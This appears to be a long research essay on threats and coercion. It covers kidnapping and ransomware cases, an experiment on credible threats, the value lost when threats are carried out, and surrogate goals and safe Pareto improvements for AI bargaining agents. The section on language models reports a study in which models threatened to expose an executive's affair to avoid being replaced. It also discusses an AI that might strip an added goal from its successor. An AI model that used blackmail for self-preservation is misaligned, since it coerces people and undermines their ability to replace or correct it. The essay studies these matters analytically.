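When kidnappers notice that one target won't pay, they may look for another target who cares about the same hostages or different ones. Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, so the guerrillas turned to corporations. They demanded food for the poor at first and cash later, and their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When companies brought their foreign staff home, the guerrillas kidnapped local employees, whom the companies felt equally obliged to ransom.

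Laws against paying ransoms haven't worked well either. Italy and Colombia outlawed payment for a time with little apparent effect. Jenkins thinks kidnapping rates depend most on what happens to the kidnappers. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, sometimes with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom is rare there because the police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely. In Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, kidnappings declined as governments destroyed the groups responsible, in some cases by brutal means that Jenkins does not endorse.

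That finding makes it risky to generalise from kidnappers to powerful AI systems. A kidnapper's threats stay small partly because he has to guard and feed each captive, and because somebody stronger is usually looking for him. If a coercer could cause harm with few resources in a place no police force could reach, the policy on concessions might matter much more than it does for kidnapping.

### Caring in public

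Lee (2013), in *Democracy, Civil Liberties, and Hostage-taking Terrorism*, argues that kidnappers choose targets that care more about the hostages' lives. Democracies place a high value on individual lives, and a free press keeps reminding voters how helpless the hostages are. Voters then push leaders to concede, especially near an election. But institutions in some democracies strictly limit what a leader can do alone, which makes it harder to strike a deal with kidnappers.

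In data on hostage events from 1978 to 2005, Lee found that countries with more civil liberties and press freedom suffered more hostage-taking, while countries with tighter constraints on the executive suffered less. These are associations, and a free press may report kidnappings that a censored one would leave out. Still, they fit the theory of threats quite well. Concern for hostages seems to attract kidnappers when it is visible and the person under pressure can give in.

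Recent cases from Nigeria show something similar for individual ransoms. ISS Africa's *Nigeria’s kidnappers exploit online public empathy to extract higher ransoms* describes families who raise ransom money on social media. In January 2024, kidnappers killed a daughter of an abducted family after it failed to pay ₦60 million (about $44,000). At least five appeals on X then raised about ₦230 million in 18 days.

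Kidnappers can see public appeals for ransom money and raise their demands in response. When a gang abducted John Arum Azi, a 28-year-old traveller, it reportedly asked for ₦30 million and came down to ₦5 million after negotiation. A video of the gang beating him then spread online, strangers began to donate, and social media reports put the new demand at between ₦15 million and ₦50 million. ISS Africa concludes that gangs now base ransoms on what everyone who has heard about the case might contribute, rather than on what the family can afford, and that they sometimes release torture videos to reach more potential donors.

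In Baumann's terms, the gang is increasing both the harm and the number of people who feel it, at almost no extra cost. Under Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, a coercer collects less from ten people who share a harm than from one person who bears it alone, but this assumes that the ten have the same total wealth as the one, whereas here each new sympathiser brings new money. The reports come from journalists and social media, and nobody has compared these cases with similar ones that got no attention, so it is unclear how much of the increase publicity caused.

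Another Nigerian case shows why targets worry about further demands. The family of Abba Musa Usman negotiated a ransom down from ₦50 million to ₦10 million and paid it. His captors then asked for motorcycles and other items.

Hurting what a target cares about can also make it less willing to deal. Petersen (2026) argues in *How anger and contempt affect hostage recovery policy* that anger makes people want to punish the hostage-takers and take more risks, while contempt makes them care less about bystanders. When both are strong, recovering the hostages matters relatively less to them. He develops the argument from the 1971 uprising at Attica prison in New York State and applies it to Israel's policy in Gaza after Hamas took hostages on 7 October 2023. Negotiations freed 105 hostages that November, but did not succeed again until January 2025. By his account, a similar deal had been available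 for at least eight months, and dozens of hostages were dying.

A government might also refuse for strategic reasons, either to discourage later kidnappings or because it thinks defeating the enemy will save more lives. Petersen picked two extreme cases to help build a theory, and they can't show how often anger overrides concern for hostages. They do show why a coercer can't assume that a worse harm makes concession more likely. The calculations for Bob treat his dislike of the harm as fixed and leave out any wish to see Alice suffer for it.

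### Locked files

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the criminals then offer to sell. The files resemble a hostage in that the criminals lock them only because the owner needs them back. A hospital's appointment records or a small firm's accounts may be worth nothing to the criminals themselves.

Unlike Alice, ransomware attackers do the damage before they make their demand. If the victim refuses, they only have to withhold the key, which takes no effort or money, so Alice's difficulty in following through hardly arises. The victim has more reason to doubt that the attackers will supply a working key after payment. A gang that expects to attack many more victims has a reason to build a reputation for supplying working keys.

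Carrying out a ransomware threat is free, so the attackers' main concern is the cost of breaking in. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking into one firm costs $500 and the ransom is $1,000. The gang makes money only if more than half of its victims pay. If automation cuts the cost of each break-in to $5, the gang makes money as long as more than one victim in 200 pays. Widespread refusal to pay would therefore discourage cheap, automated attacks much less than an expensive attack aimed at a single company.

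Attackers may also copy the files and threaten to publish them. This comes closer to a value-targeted threat, since publication usually doesn't benefit the gang but may matter a great deal to patients or clients. It is harder to settle by payment, because the victim can't check that the gang has deleted every copy. Good backups protect a firm from losing its files but don't prevent their publication.

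Ransomware shows that people can make a business out of harm that has almost no value to them in itself. But its threats are credible because carrying them out takes few resources, so it doesn't test the hardest part of the theory, the disputed case of large-scale threats that would require a lot of resources to carry out.

### An experiment on costly threats

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested that harder case in a laboratory. In one version of their basic game, a divider can either share, which gives her $7 and the responder $13, or grab. If she grabs, the responder can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. Punishing costs him $3, so a responder who cares only about money will accept, and a divider who knows this will grab.

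Their theory adds anger. A responder is frustrated if the best he can now get is less than he expected. If he expected $13 and can get at most $3, his frustration is 10. The model multiplies this by the $17 the divider would keep and by his sensitivity to anger, then subtracts the result from the value to him of letting her keep the money. He prefers to punish her if 170 times his sensitivity is more than the $3 he would give up, which means a sensitivity above about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab the money, he feels no frustration and takes the $3.

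A threat can therefore help create the motive for carrying it out. A responder who has said "if you grab, I will punish you" and thinks the divider believes him now expects her to share. If she grabs anyway, he is angrier than if he had said nothing.

The experiment had 294 participants at Virginia Tech. Each played 20 rounds with changing partners, and the computer picked one round for payment. In half of the sessions, responders could send dividers a message in their own words, and 54 per cent of the messages contained threats. Some rounds used a longer version of the game, in which the divider had to grab twice and the responder could write to her after the first grab.

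Dividers shared 58 per cent of the time when messages were possible and 41 per cent when they weren't. After a grab, responders who had made a threat carried it out 43 per cent of the time in both the basic game and the longer one. Those who had sent some other message punished 18 per cent of the time in the basic game and 23 per cent in the longer one, though the 23 per cent figure counts only rounds that reached the responder's decision.

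People who make threats may simply be the kind of people who punish, so Dufwenberg and colleagues also compared each participant's behaviour across rounds. The odds that a responder would punish were more than three times as high after he had made a threat. However, responders chose when to threaten, and may have done so in the rounds when they already felt like punishing. About 30 per cent of grabs were punished whether or not participants could send messages, so the ability to communicate changed who punished more clearly than how much punishment took place.

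More than half of the threats that failed were bluffs, and dividers seem to have taken threats too seriously. In the basic game, messages raised the dividers' average estimate of the chance of punishment from 41 to 60 per cent, while responders' stated plans to punish rose only from 38 to 45 per cent. In the longer game, dividers who received a message without a threat became less worried about punishment than before, which suggests that failing to make a threat can look like weakness once people expect one.

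Responders punished far less often when punishing cost them more. Without messages, they punished 65 per cent of grabs when it cost $1 and 8 per cent when it cost $5. The threat ratios in those two versions were 19 and 3. With messages, the punishment rates were 50 and 20 per cent, and dividers shared 85 per cent of the time in the $1 version and 25 per cent in the $5 version.

These results are evidence against the view that people never carry out a threat in a single encounter when doing so leaves them worse off. But the responders were defending themselves against a grab, much as people do when they reject an unfair offer in the Ultimatum Game. Someone who threatens to hurt a stranger unless paid might feel less righteous when the stranger refuses, though they could still be frustrated if they had counted on the money. An AI system may not have anything like anger, in which case it would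 need some other kind of commitment, such as a reputation or a successor bound to carry out the threat.

### Language models in scripted tests

Language models have made threats of this general kind in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, models handled email for a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan, although nobody had told them to blackmail him.

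The affair was useful to the model only because the executive wanted to hide it, so the threat meets the test for a value-targeted threat. The model had inferred from ordinary correspondence what he feared. Carrying out the threat would have taken one more email, so, as with ransomware, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would use substantial resources to cause harm after a refusal.

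The researchers had also deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. A high rate of blackmail in such a scenario shows that a model will sometimes use blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often models do so in ordinary use, where they usually have other options. Developers have since replaced the models tested in 2025, and their rates are a poor guide to newer models with different training.

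In other experiments, including Oesterheld and colleagues' 2026 work on surrogate goals, the model receives the threats. A test closer to the main worry would give an AI system a budget, several rivals with different values, and the freedom to trade with them, take from them or threaten them. The experimenters could then change what a rival cared about and see whether the system changed the harm it threatened. They would also need to let some rivals refuse and make threats expensive to carry out. Even so, a simulation with play money would not settle what a system would do with real resources and on a much larger scale.

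## How much value carried-out threats could destroy

Nobody can test what threats would do to a civilisation that controls whole galaxies, so estimates of the damage rely on arithmetic. The main published calculation is in *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay that describes Alice's threat to mistreat animals. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote it, are fairly hopeful about bargaining. In one example, most people have common-sense values and make the Milky Way close to ideal by their own standards. A smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible and gets every other reachable galaxy. Each group ends up with nearly the best future it could imagine. Threats could spoil such a bargain, even if coercers rarely carry them out.

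The essay measures futures on a scale where human extinction is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. A "mostly-great" future is worth at least 0.5. These values depend on which moral view is correct, and the authors are very unsure about that.

### One per cent of all resources

In a footnote, Forethought supposes that carried-out threats use up 1 per cent of all resources. If bads and goods weigh equally, even the worst possible threats lower the value of the future by only two percentage points, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm they do instead. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same threats make the future worse than extinction.

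To put this as a formula, let f be the share of resources that goes into the worst harms, and let a unit of resources spent on harm count w times as much as a unit spent on good. The value of the future is then

(1 − f) − wf = 1 − (1 + w)f.

It reaches zero when f = 1/(1 + w).

| w | Value when f is 1% | Share that destroys half the value | Share that destroys all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 25% | 50% |
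| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much sacrifice would be justified. If w is 100 and threats would otherwise take 0.1 per cent of resources, preventing them all would be worth giving up to about 10 per cent of everything. If w is 1 instead, it would be worth giving up only 0.2 per cent.

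The formula assumes that all other resources go to the best possible use, which neither author expects. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of the essay, gives MacAskill's best guess that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best one on average. He also sets s-risks aside in his optimism about trade, and calls this "a big caveat".

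If the remaining resources do only a tenth as much good as they could, while coercers still choose the worst harms, then carrying out threats wipes out all the value with a smaller share of resources. That share falls from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent when w is 100, and from 50 per cent to 9 per cent when w is 1.

### How goods and bads add up

So far we have assumed that a second flourishing galaxy is worth as much as the first. Many people find this hard to accept, because it implies that a tiny chance of filling the universe with good things is worth more than a guaranteed utopia in our own solar system. One alternative is to put a ceiling on how good the future can be. *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay, shows that the effect of the ceiling depends on whether one subtracts the bads from the goods before applying it, or applies it to the goods alone, values the bads separately, and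 then adds the two results.

A simple curve makes the difference clear. Let x star systems full of good things be worth x/(1 + x), so that the first gets halfway to the ceiling of 1 and later ones add less and less. Let bads follow the same curve downwards, towards a floor of −1. Humanity could affect about 10²² stars. If 1 per cent of them go to harms, and bads weigh the same as goods, then:

- With no ceiling, the future is worth 0.98, as before.
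- If one subtracts the bads first, the equivalent of 98 per cent of the stars is left, which is still far more than anyone needs to get close to the ceiling. The future is worth almost exactly 1.
- If one counts them separately, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads almost −1, so the future is worth about nothing.

On the separate count, one star system's worth of harm among 10²² is enough to lose half the value.

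Forethought uses these distinctions to judge whether trade would still lead to a mostly-great future if carried-out threats took a small but meaningful share of resources:

| Moral view | Bads weigh about as much as goods | Bads weigh much more |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, with bads subtracted first | Likely | Unlikely |
| Ceiling, with bads counted separately | Unlikely, and worth nothing at best if the floor is as deep as the ceiling is high | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction if the floor is much deeper or there is none |
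| No ceiling | Uncertain | Unlikely |

The entry is "uncertain" mainly because groups that always want more resources have less to gain by trading with each other. Threats reduce the value by only two points in that case.

The "unlikely" entry in the top row needs a qualification, because with a low ceiling, threats do hardly any damage until they reach the break-even share, and then do nearly all of it at once. Suppose w is 100. If threats take 0.9 per cent of the stars, the goods still outweigh the bads by the equivalent of about 9 × 10²⁰ star systems, and the future is worth almost 1. At 1 per cent, the bads outweigh the goods by 10²⁰ star systems, and the value drops almost to the floor. *No Easy Eutopia* treats such jumps as a reason to doubt the views that imply them. If a million galaxies of horrors exactly cancelled out some larger number of good galaxies, adding one utopia around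 a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

A floor under the bads would limit what threats can destroy, since a future already near the floor can't get much worse. But a floor also has strange consequences. In a world full of suffering with nothing good in it, someone who counts goods and bads separately could approve of adding any amount of suffering in return for a little happiness. *No Easy Eutopia* therefore regards separate counting, with a ceiling on the goods but no floor under the bads, as perhaps the least implausible kind of view with a ceiling. Carried-out threats also do the most damage on this kind of view.

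Forethought adds that if people could prevent these threats, the future would still fall short of mostly-great only on views that put no ceiling on value. That seems too optimistic for views that count goods and harms separately. If one star system's worth of harm is enough to lose half the value, ordinary cruelty or neglect could cause that loss without anyone making threats. Trade would have to eliminate almost all of that harm too.

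The result also depends on what the ceiling covers. If it covers the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is so small that the curve is nearly straight over that range, and the first formula applies again. The other results hold only if the ceiling is low and covers just the difference humanity makes.

"Rare" can also mean either that threats are certain to take 1 per cent of resources or that there is a 1 per cent chance they take everything. With no ceiling and equal weights, both cases are worth 0.98 on average. With separate counting and an equally deep floor, the certain 1 per cent loss leaves a future worth nothing, while the 1 per cent chance of total ruin is still worth 0.98 on average. On that view, it is much better for threats to be unlikely than small.

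Someone unsure which view is right could average the values they assign. *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with three views, each given a one-third chance of being correct. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad. The average is −3,334, so a 1-in-3,335 chance of that future would cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future. The essay warns that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because the three views need not assign the same value to the difference between the best future and extinction.

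### Why harm might count for more

A high w can come from ethics, engineering, or both. If someone thinks a unit of suffering matters ten times as much as a unit of happiness, and suffering takes a tenth of the resources that happiness takes to produce, then w is 100.

Some philosophers give suffering much more weight than that. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several, including Ingemar Hedenius, who held that no amount of good can counterbalance some kinds of suffering. On his view, no finite w is high enough, and even one carried-out threat that caused such suffering would do harm that the rest of the future couldn't make up for.

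Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagined computer hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware designed to do the same for pain. By symmetry, he expected the two to be equally efficient. If he is right, w is close to 1 for anyone who thinks pleasure and pain matter equally.

Knutsson (2017) replied that it is very unclear what a unit of pleasure or pain would be, and that talk of such units may be meaningless. He compared the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One proposal defines the unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but it is unclear what would count as such a difference in a machine built to produce as many as possible. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

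The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, so nothing positive would match extreme agony.

People may therefore disagree about w for moral or technological reasons. Knutsson points out that if two utilitarians would accept different trades between pleasure-making and pain-making machines, we can't tell from their choices which kind of disagreement they have. New evidence about the machines could settle only a technological one. Nobody has yet measured w, and the figure of 100 is an illustration.

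### Losing resources without any harm

Threats can destroy value even if everyone gives in and no threat is carried out. Forethought notes that people with the best values may be less willing than others to make threats. They could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous groups.

Suppose these people own 10 per cent of all resources and would put them to the best use, while everyone else's spending is worth nothing by their values. Without threats, the future is worth 0.10. Now suppose coercers demand half of what each of them owns, and four in five pay. The group loses 4 per cent of all resources, so the future is worth 0.06 before counting any harm.

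Now suppose that carrying out each threat uses half the amount of resources demanded, and that the coercers follow through against everyone who refuses. Another 0.5 per cent of all resources then goes into harms. If w is 1, these harms lower the value only slightly, to 0.055, and the payments account for most of the loss, but if w is 100, the harms lower the value to −0.44 and the payments account for little of the loss.

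Handing over galaxies in response to threats does the most damage on views that set no upper limit on how much good is possible, because each galaxy given up is a galaxy's worth of good lost. If the limit is low, those who gave in could still do almost everything they wanted with what they had left.

### How large the share could be

The essay gives no evidence that f would be 1 per cent. Humanity might eventually reach 20 billion galaxies, so 1 per cent would mean using 200 million of them to hurt somebody. If agents bargain well, f could be close to zero, since in Nash's model nobody carries out a threat. But commitments that can't be undone could lead agents to carry out threats. Some decision theories also leave agents more exposed to threats than others, which Forethought acknowledges but leaves out of the essay.

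A coercer's own interests put some limit on f. To profit on average, it has to collect more in payments than it spends on carrying out threats, and its targets can't pay more than they own. In the example, the coercers collected 4 per cent of all resources and spent 0.5 per cent. If the targets owned only a millionth of all resources, carrying out threats against them should use less than a millionth on average. Even with w at 100, the loss would be less than 0.0001 on the scale from extinction to the best future, though it could still be up to 100 times the good the targets could have done with their own resources. The limit fails if coercers misjudge their chances, enjoy the harm, or want something worth more to them than any payment, such as a deciding vote.

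Coercers also may not choose the worst harm, mainly because they aim at what their targets disvalue, and a target may be wrong about what is bad. If Bob fears the burning of manuscripts most, but only suffering really matters, carrying out the threat wastes resources but does little further damage. A coercer that wants to threaten only a modest amount of harm doesn't necessarily choose a milder kind, because the most efficient way to produce any given amount is to use whatever hurts most per unit of resources. Its restraint would then lower f but not w.

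A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether threats would still be bad in expectation if objective moral truths exist, since more intelligent agents should get better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. Better judgement might well stop people from worrying about the wrong things, but it wouldn't necessarily stop threats, because Alice could agree with Bob that cruelty is wrong and still threaten it. It might even make successful threats worse, because they would be aimed at bringing about things that really are bad.

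Public replies have otherwise mostly addressed other parts of the argument. In the comments on the essay's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers discussed moral progress and the concentration of power, and didn't challenge the calculation. One reader argued that concentrating power makes outcomes more variable, which is bad if value levels off as more power goes to people with good values. Moorhouse agreed, but added that views on which goods level off this way tend to be more sensitive to bads. He wrote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion with readers that the expected amount of bad might grow with the number of actors, much as the amount of good does. Spreading power more widely could then bring in both more people with good values and more potential coercers.

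In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, another reader cited value-destroying threats as one reason to doubt that humanity will ever reach a near-best future, and suggested aiming for steady improvement instead. Moorhouse also acknowledged there that he and MacAskill had left negative futures out of the essay series to keep the argument focused. He said they considered such futures neither negligible nor very unlikely in absolute terms.

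## Changing what a threat would hit

When Forethought's calculation gives a bad result, most of the damage comes from what coercers create by carrying out threats, and much less from the resources they use up. Designers of an AI system might therefore try to give coercers something harmless to threaten. A surrogate goal is an extra goal added to an agent for this purpose, and thwarting it hurts nobody.

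Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea to the competitor who will spend $100 on hostile advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has handed his business decisions to an AI agent. The steps are then:

1. Bob makes the agent mind the competitor burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on advertisements against him.
2. The competitor finds out about this and believes it.
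3. She threatens to burn $100, instead of threatening to advertise, unless Bob leaves the market.
4. The agent responds as it would have responded to the threat of advertisements. If it concedes, Bob leaves the market.
5. If it refuses and she follows through, she is $100 poorer and Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $1,000, the advertisements would cost him $2,000, and the agent concedes to either threat 70 per cent of the time. If the competitor always carries out her threat when the agent refuses, the threat to advertise costs Bob $1,300 on average and the threat to burn money costs him $700. The competitor does equally well either way, because she succeeds just as often and spends the same $100 when she fails.

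Bob still loses his place in the market whenever the agent concedes. Baumann says in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the method addresses only the harm from carrying out threats, and that preventing extortion itself needs other measures. But the harm from carrying out threats could be most of what is at stake. In Forethought's example, harms that use 1 per cent of all resources can leave the future slightly worse than extinction. If coercers only destroyed that 1 per cent, the future would be worth 0.99.

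Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. He suggests that people's anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book may work similarly, though he calls this debatable.

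The method works only if the coercer gains nothing from the harm itself. A rival who would win Bob's customers by advertising has a reason to advertise, and burning money would not win those customers.

### When a coercer would switch

The competitor has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. Suppose the agent concedes to 60 per cent of threats to advertise and would concede to threats to burn money at the same rate, but the competitor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the agent's concern about burning money is fake. She then expects a threat to burn money to succeed only 48 per cent of the time, so she will threaten to advertise instead. To make the two threats equally attractive to her, the agent would have to concede to 75 per cent of threats to burn money.

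Observers usually learn what an agent cares about by watching what it does. If it goes to great trouble to stay alive, it evidently cares about survival. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect everyday behaviour, since pursuing it would waste resources, so observers have little evidence that the agent has one. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a tension between credibility and non-interference. The agent could devote a few resources to the surrogate goal to show it is real. It would be better if its builders made all its goals transparent. They should also announce the surrogate goal before adding it, because an agent that already has one has a reason not to disclose it. If the coercer still thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, she will threaten the original goal, which the agent still cares about, and Bob is no worse off than before.

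The coercer must also not mind carrying out the new threat more than the old one, and ideally not much less. In an earlier example, mistreating animals upset Alice half as much as it upset Bob, so she needed a 67 per cent chance of success before it was worth demanding all his money. A surrogate goal that made Bob's agent mind her burning $500 as much as the mistreatment would reduce that to 5 per cent, making an unattractive threat attractive. Baumann notes a similar legal problem, since death threats are illegal but threats to make platinum spheres may not be.

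Bob might prefer a surrogate goal that made threats harder. Baumann warns that coercers might punish him for adopting one, and would aim the punishment at his original goal, because that is what he cares about when he decides. Baumann therefore recommends a change that makes threats neither more nor less attractive. The surrogate goal may have to change again if costs do, for example if better mining makes platinum cheap.

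Finally, for any demand, the agent has to be as likely to concede to the harmless threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) calls this concession equivalence and points out that it doesn't require the agent to have a new preference. If the two threats are exactly equivalent, though, the coercer has no reason to switch to the harmless one. Making it slightly easier to carry out would give her a reason. Bob could instead make his agent less willing to concede to threats against the original goal, but this could backfire if a coercer failed to notice the surrogate goal.

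Even then, a coercer might threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that a coercer who wants more pressure can threaten to create a bigger sphere.

Shared values cause a more serious difficulty. Mistreating an animal upsets everyone who cares about animals, whereas burning money upsets only agents with that surrogate goal. Alice may therefore keep threatening animals to pressure many people at once. If they all adopted the same surrogate goal, she could pressure all of them, including some who had little in common before, by threatening to burn money. Baumann proposes that agents choose surrogate goals that overlap exactly as much as their original goals do. He sees no obvious way for them to coordinate on this, and some might gain by choosing a goal other than the one assigned to them.

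### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Parties can find it hard to agree on one when they disagree about what will happen otherwise. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who does, even though they are about to crash.

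A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would originally have used. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022, and surrogate goals are one example. With a surrogate goal, the competitor and Bob's agent face the same choice as before, with the same consequences by their own standards. Only Bob's result changes, and only if the agent refuses and the competitor carries out the threat.

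Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a version of Chicken. The first number in each pair is the first driver's payoff:

| What the drivers do | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep going | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first keeps going, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second keeps going | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
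| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each number in the replacement game is half the original number plus 2.5. Rescaling a player's payoffs this way doesn't change how the player compares gambles, so each driver has the same reasons as before to keep going or swerve. The drivers play the replacement game by writing their choices on paper and revealing them together. Binding commitments then determine what they really do and who pays whom. The gains come from an extra option for the second driver that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it without being paid, but its total payoff is higher than that of any other outcome.

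In ordinary Chicken, which lacks that option, the method fails. When only one driver swerves, neither can do better without the other doing worse, so the new game would have to leave both the 5 and the 1 unchanged. But if a formula that multiplies a player's payoffs by one number and adds another leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged, so each driver would still lose 9 in a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can get around such limits by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. This makes an improvement possible in almost any game where the total payoff isn't fixed. In tests on randomly generated games, letting the players pay each other also made SPIs much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

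Other SPIs replace only the outcomes that both sides want to avoid. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties about to go to war over territory. The parties could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

They also study computer programs that can read each other's code. For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their usual strategies. If those strategies would clash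 and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, the programs adopt it. Otherwise, each follows its usual strategy.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each party will be willing to use such a program because doing so never leaves it worse off. The main assumption is that no party expects the others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. Each party will also accept a fallback that gives everyone at least their lowest payoff from any efficient deal, which is 1 here. An employer whose assistant insists on the best slot gets no more from this fallback than if the assistant had given way.

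### What the target knows and what the coercer knows

For a surrogate goal to leave the attractiveness of threats unchanged, Bob needs to know what each threat would cost the coercer. He may have no idea how much Alice dislikes mistreating animals or how worried she is about the police. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this uncertainty. Let T be the harm from a threat against the original goal and p the chance that the coercer carries out her threat. Let θO and θS be her payoffs from carrying out the original and the surrogate threat, which only she knows. She threatens the surrogate goal if θS is larger, so on average it saves the target

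p × T × P(θS > θO).

A threat that costs the coercer less also puts her in a stronger bargaining position. Under Nash's rule, the payment rises by half of whatever she saves, so the target's average loss is

α × E[max(θS − θO, 0)] / 2,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. Baumann's example draws each of the coercer's payoffs from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and varies how much better the surrogate threat is for her on average. For a fully credible threat, his formulas give:

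| Average advantage of the surrogate threat to the coercer | Chance that she uses it | Target's average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

If the harm would be 100 units and the coercer carries out one threat in 20, the best choice in the table is an advantage of 2, where the target saves about 4.6 units and gives up 1.0. If the harm would be only 10 units, the target gives up more than it saves in every row. Surrogate goals therefore look most useful against the worst threats, but they can still fail, since even in the best row Alice threatens the original goal 8 per cent of the time.

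Coercers may also be unsure how the agent will respond. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers a coercer who knows how vulnerable the original goal is to threats but has only a rough idea of how vulnerable the surrogate goal is. If she mainly wants to avoid threatening someone who won't respond, she will prefer to threaten the original goal. In one of his examples, if her estimate for the surrogate goal could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7 either way, she will switch to it only if her middle estimate of its vulnerability is at least 65 per cent higher than the original goal's. If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 7.4, it has to be more than seven times as high. A risk-seeking coercer might switch without any such advantage. Baumann doesn't know whether real coercers would be cautious enough to make this a serious problem.

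### Incentives to demand more

If conflict becomes less harmful, people have less reason to avoid it. In the meeting example, an assistant that can't renegotiate should insist on its favourite slot only if it thinks the other is more than 25 per cent likely to give way. Once both accept slot 3 as a fallback, insisting is better if there is any chance that the other will give way. An assistant that foresees this may refuse to renegotiate.

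Bob faces the same temptation with surrogate goals. Once he knows that his competitor will only burn her own money, he would like his agent to refuse her demands every time. If she expects him to arrange this, she will ignore the surrogate goal and threaten to advertise. He can avoid the problem by adding the surrogate goal first and leaving later bargaining decisions to the agent, which minds if she burns money. But he may have made many relevant decisions before then, including which agent to buy. If many businesses use surrogate goals, each has a reason to choose a slightly more stubborn agent, and a coercer may be unable to tell whether a business would have chosen the same agent without a surrogate goal.

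DiGiovanni describes two tests for whether an SPI has affected an agent's demands. Under participation independence, the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent might ask for 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart joins, but it would have asked for only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't. This agent passes the first test but fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether an SPI needs to pass both.

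### Would the agent keep the added goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, argues in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI would want to remove the added goal. In his version, the AI considers a sheet of paper with a certain string of characters the worst thing that could exist. Coercers would then threaten to produce such sheets. The AI could see that nobody would have a reason to produce them if the AI didn't mind them, so it would leave that goal out when designing its successor.

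Yudkowsky considers choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that deleting the goal wouldn't be enough to prevent it. The AI would then have to care enough about the event to attract the worst threats, but not so much that it devotes all its efforts to preventing the event. These requirements seem hard to combine.

Baumann replies that the AI could also care about keeping its goals as they are, though he admits that ruling out all changes might prevent useful ones. An updateless agent may not need a new goal, because it will treat threats to produce platinum spheres as seriously as threats against its original goal if that is the best policy. DiGiovanni's concession equivalence has the same advantage. In both cases, the agent has to keep to its policy after a threat arrives, even though conceding would then protect nothing it originally cared about.

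### The gap in the justification

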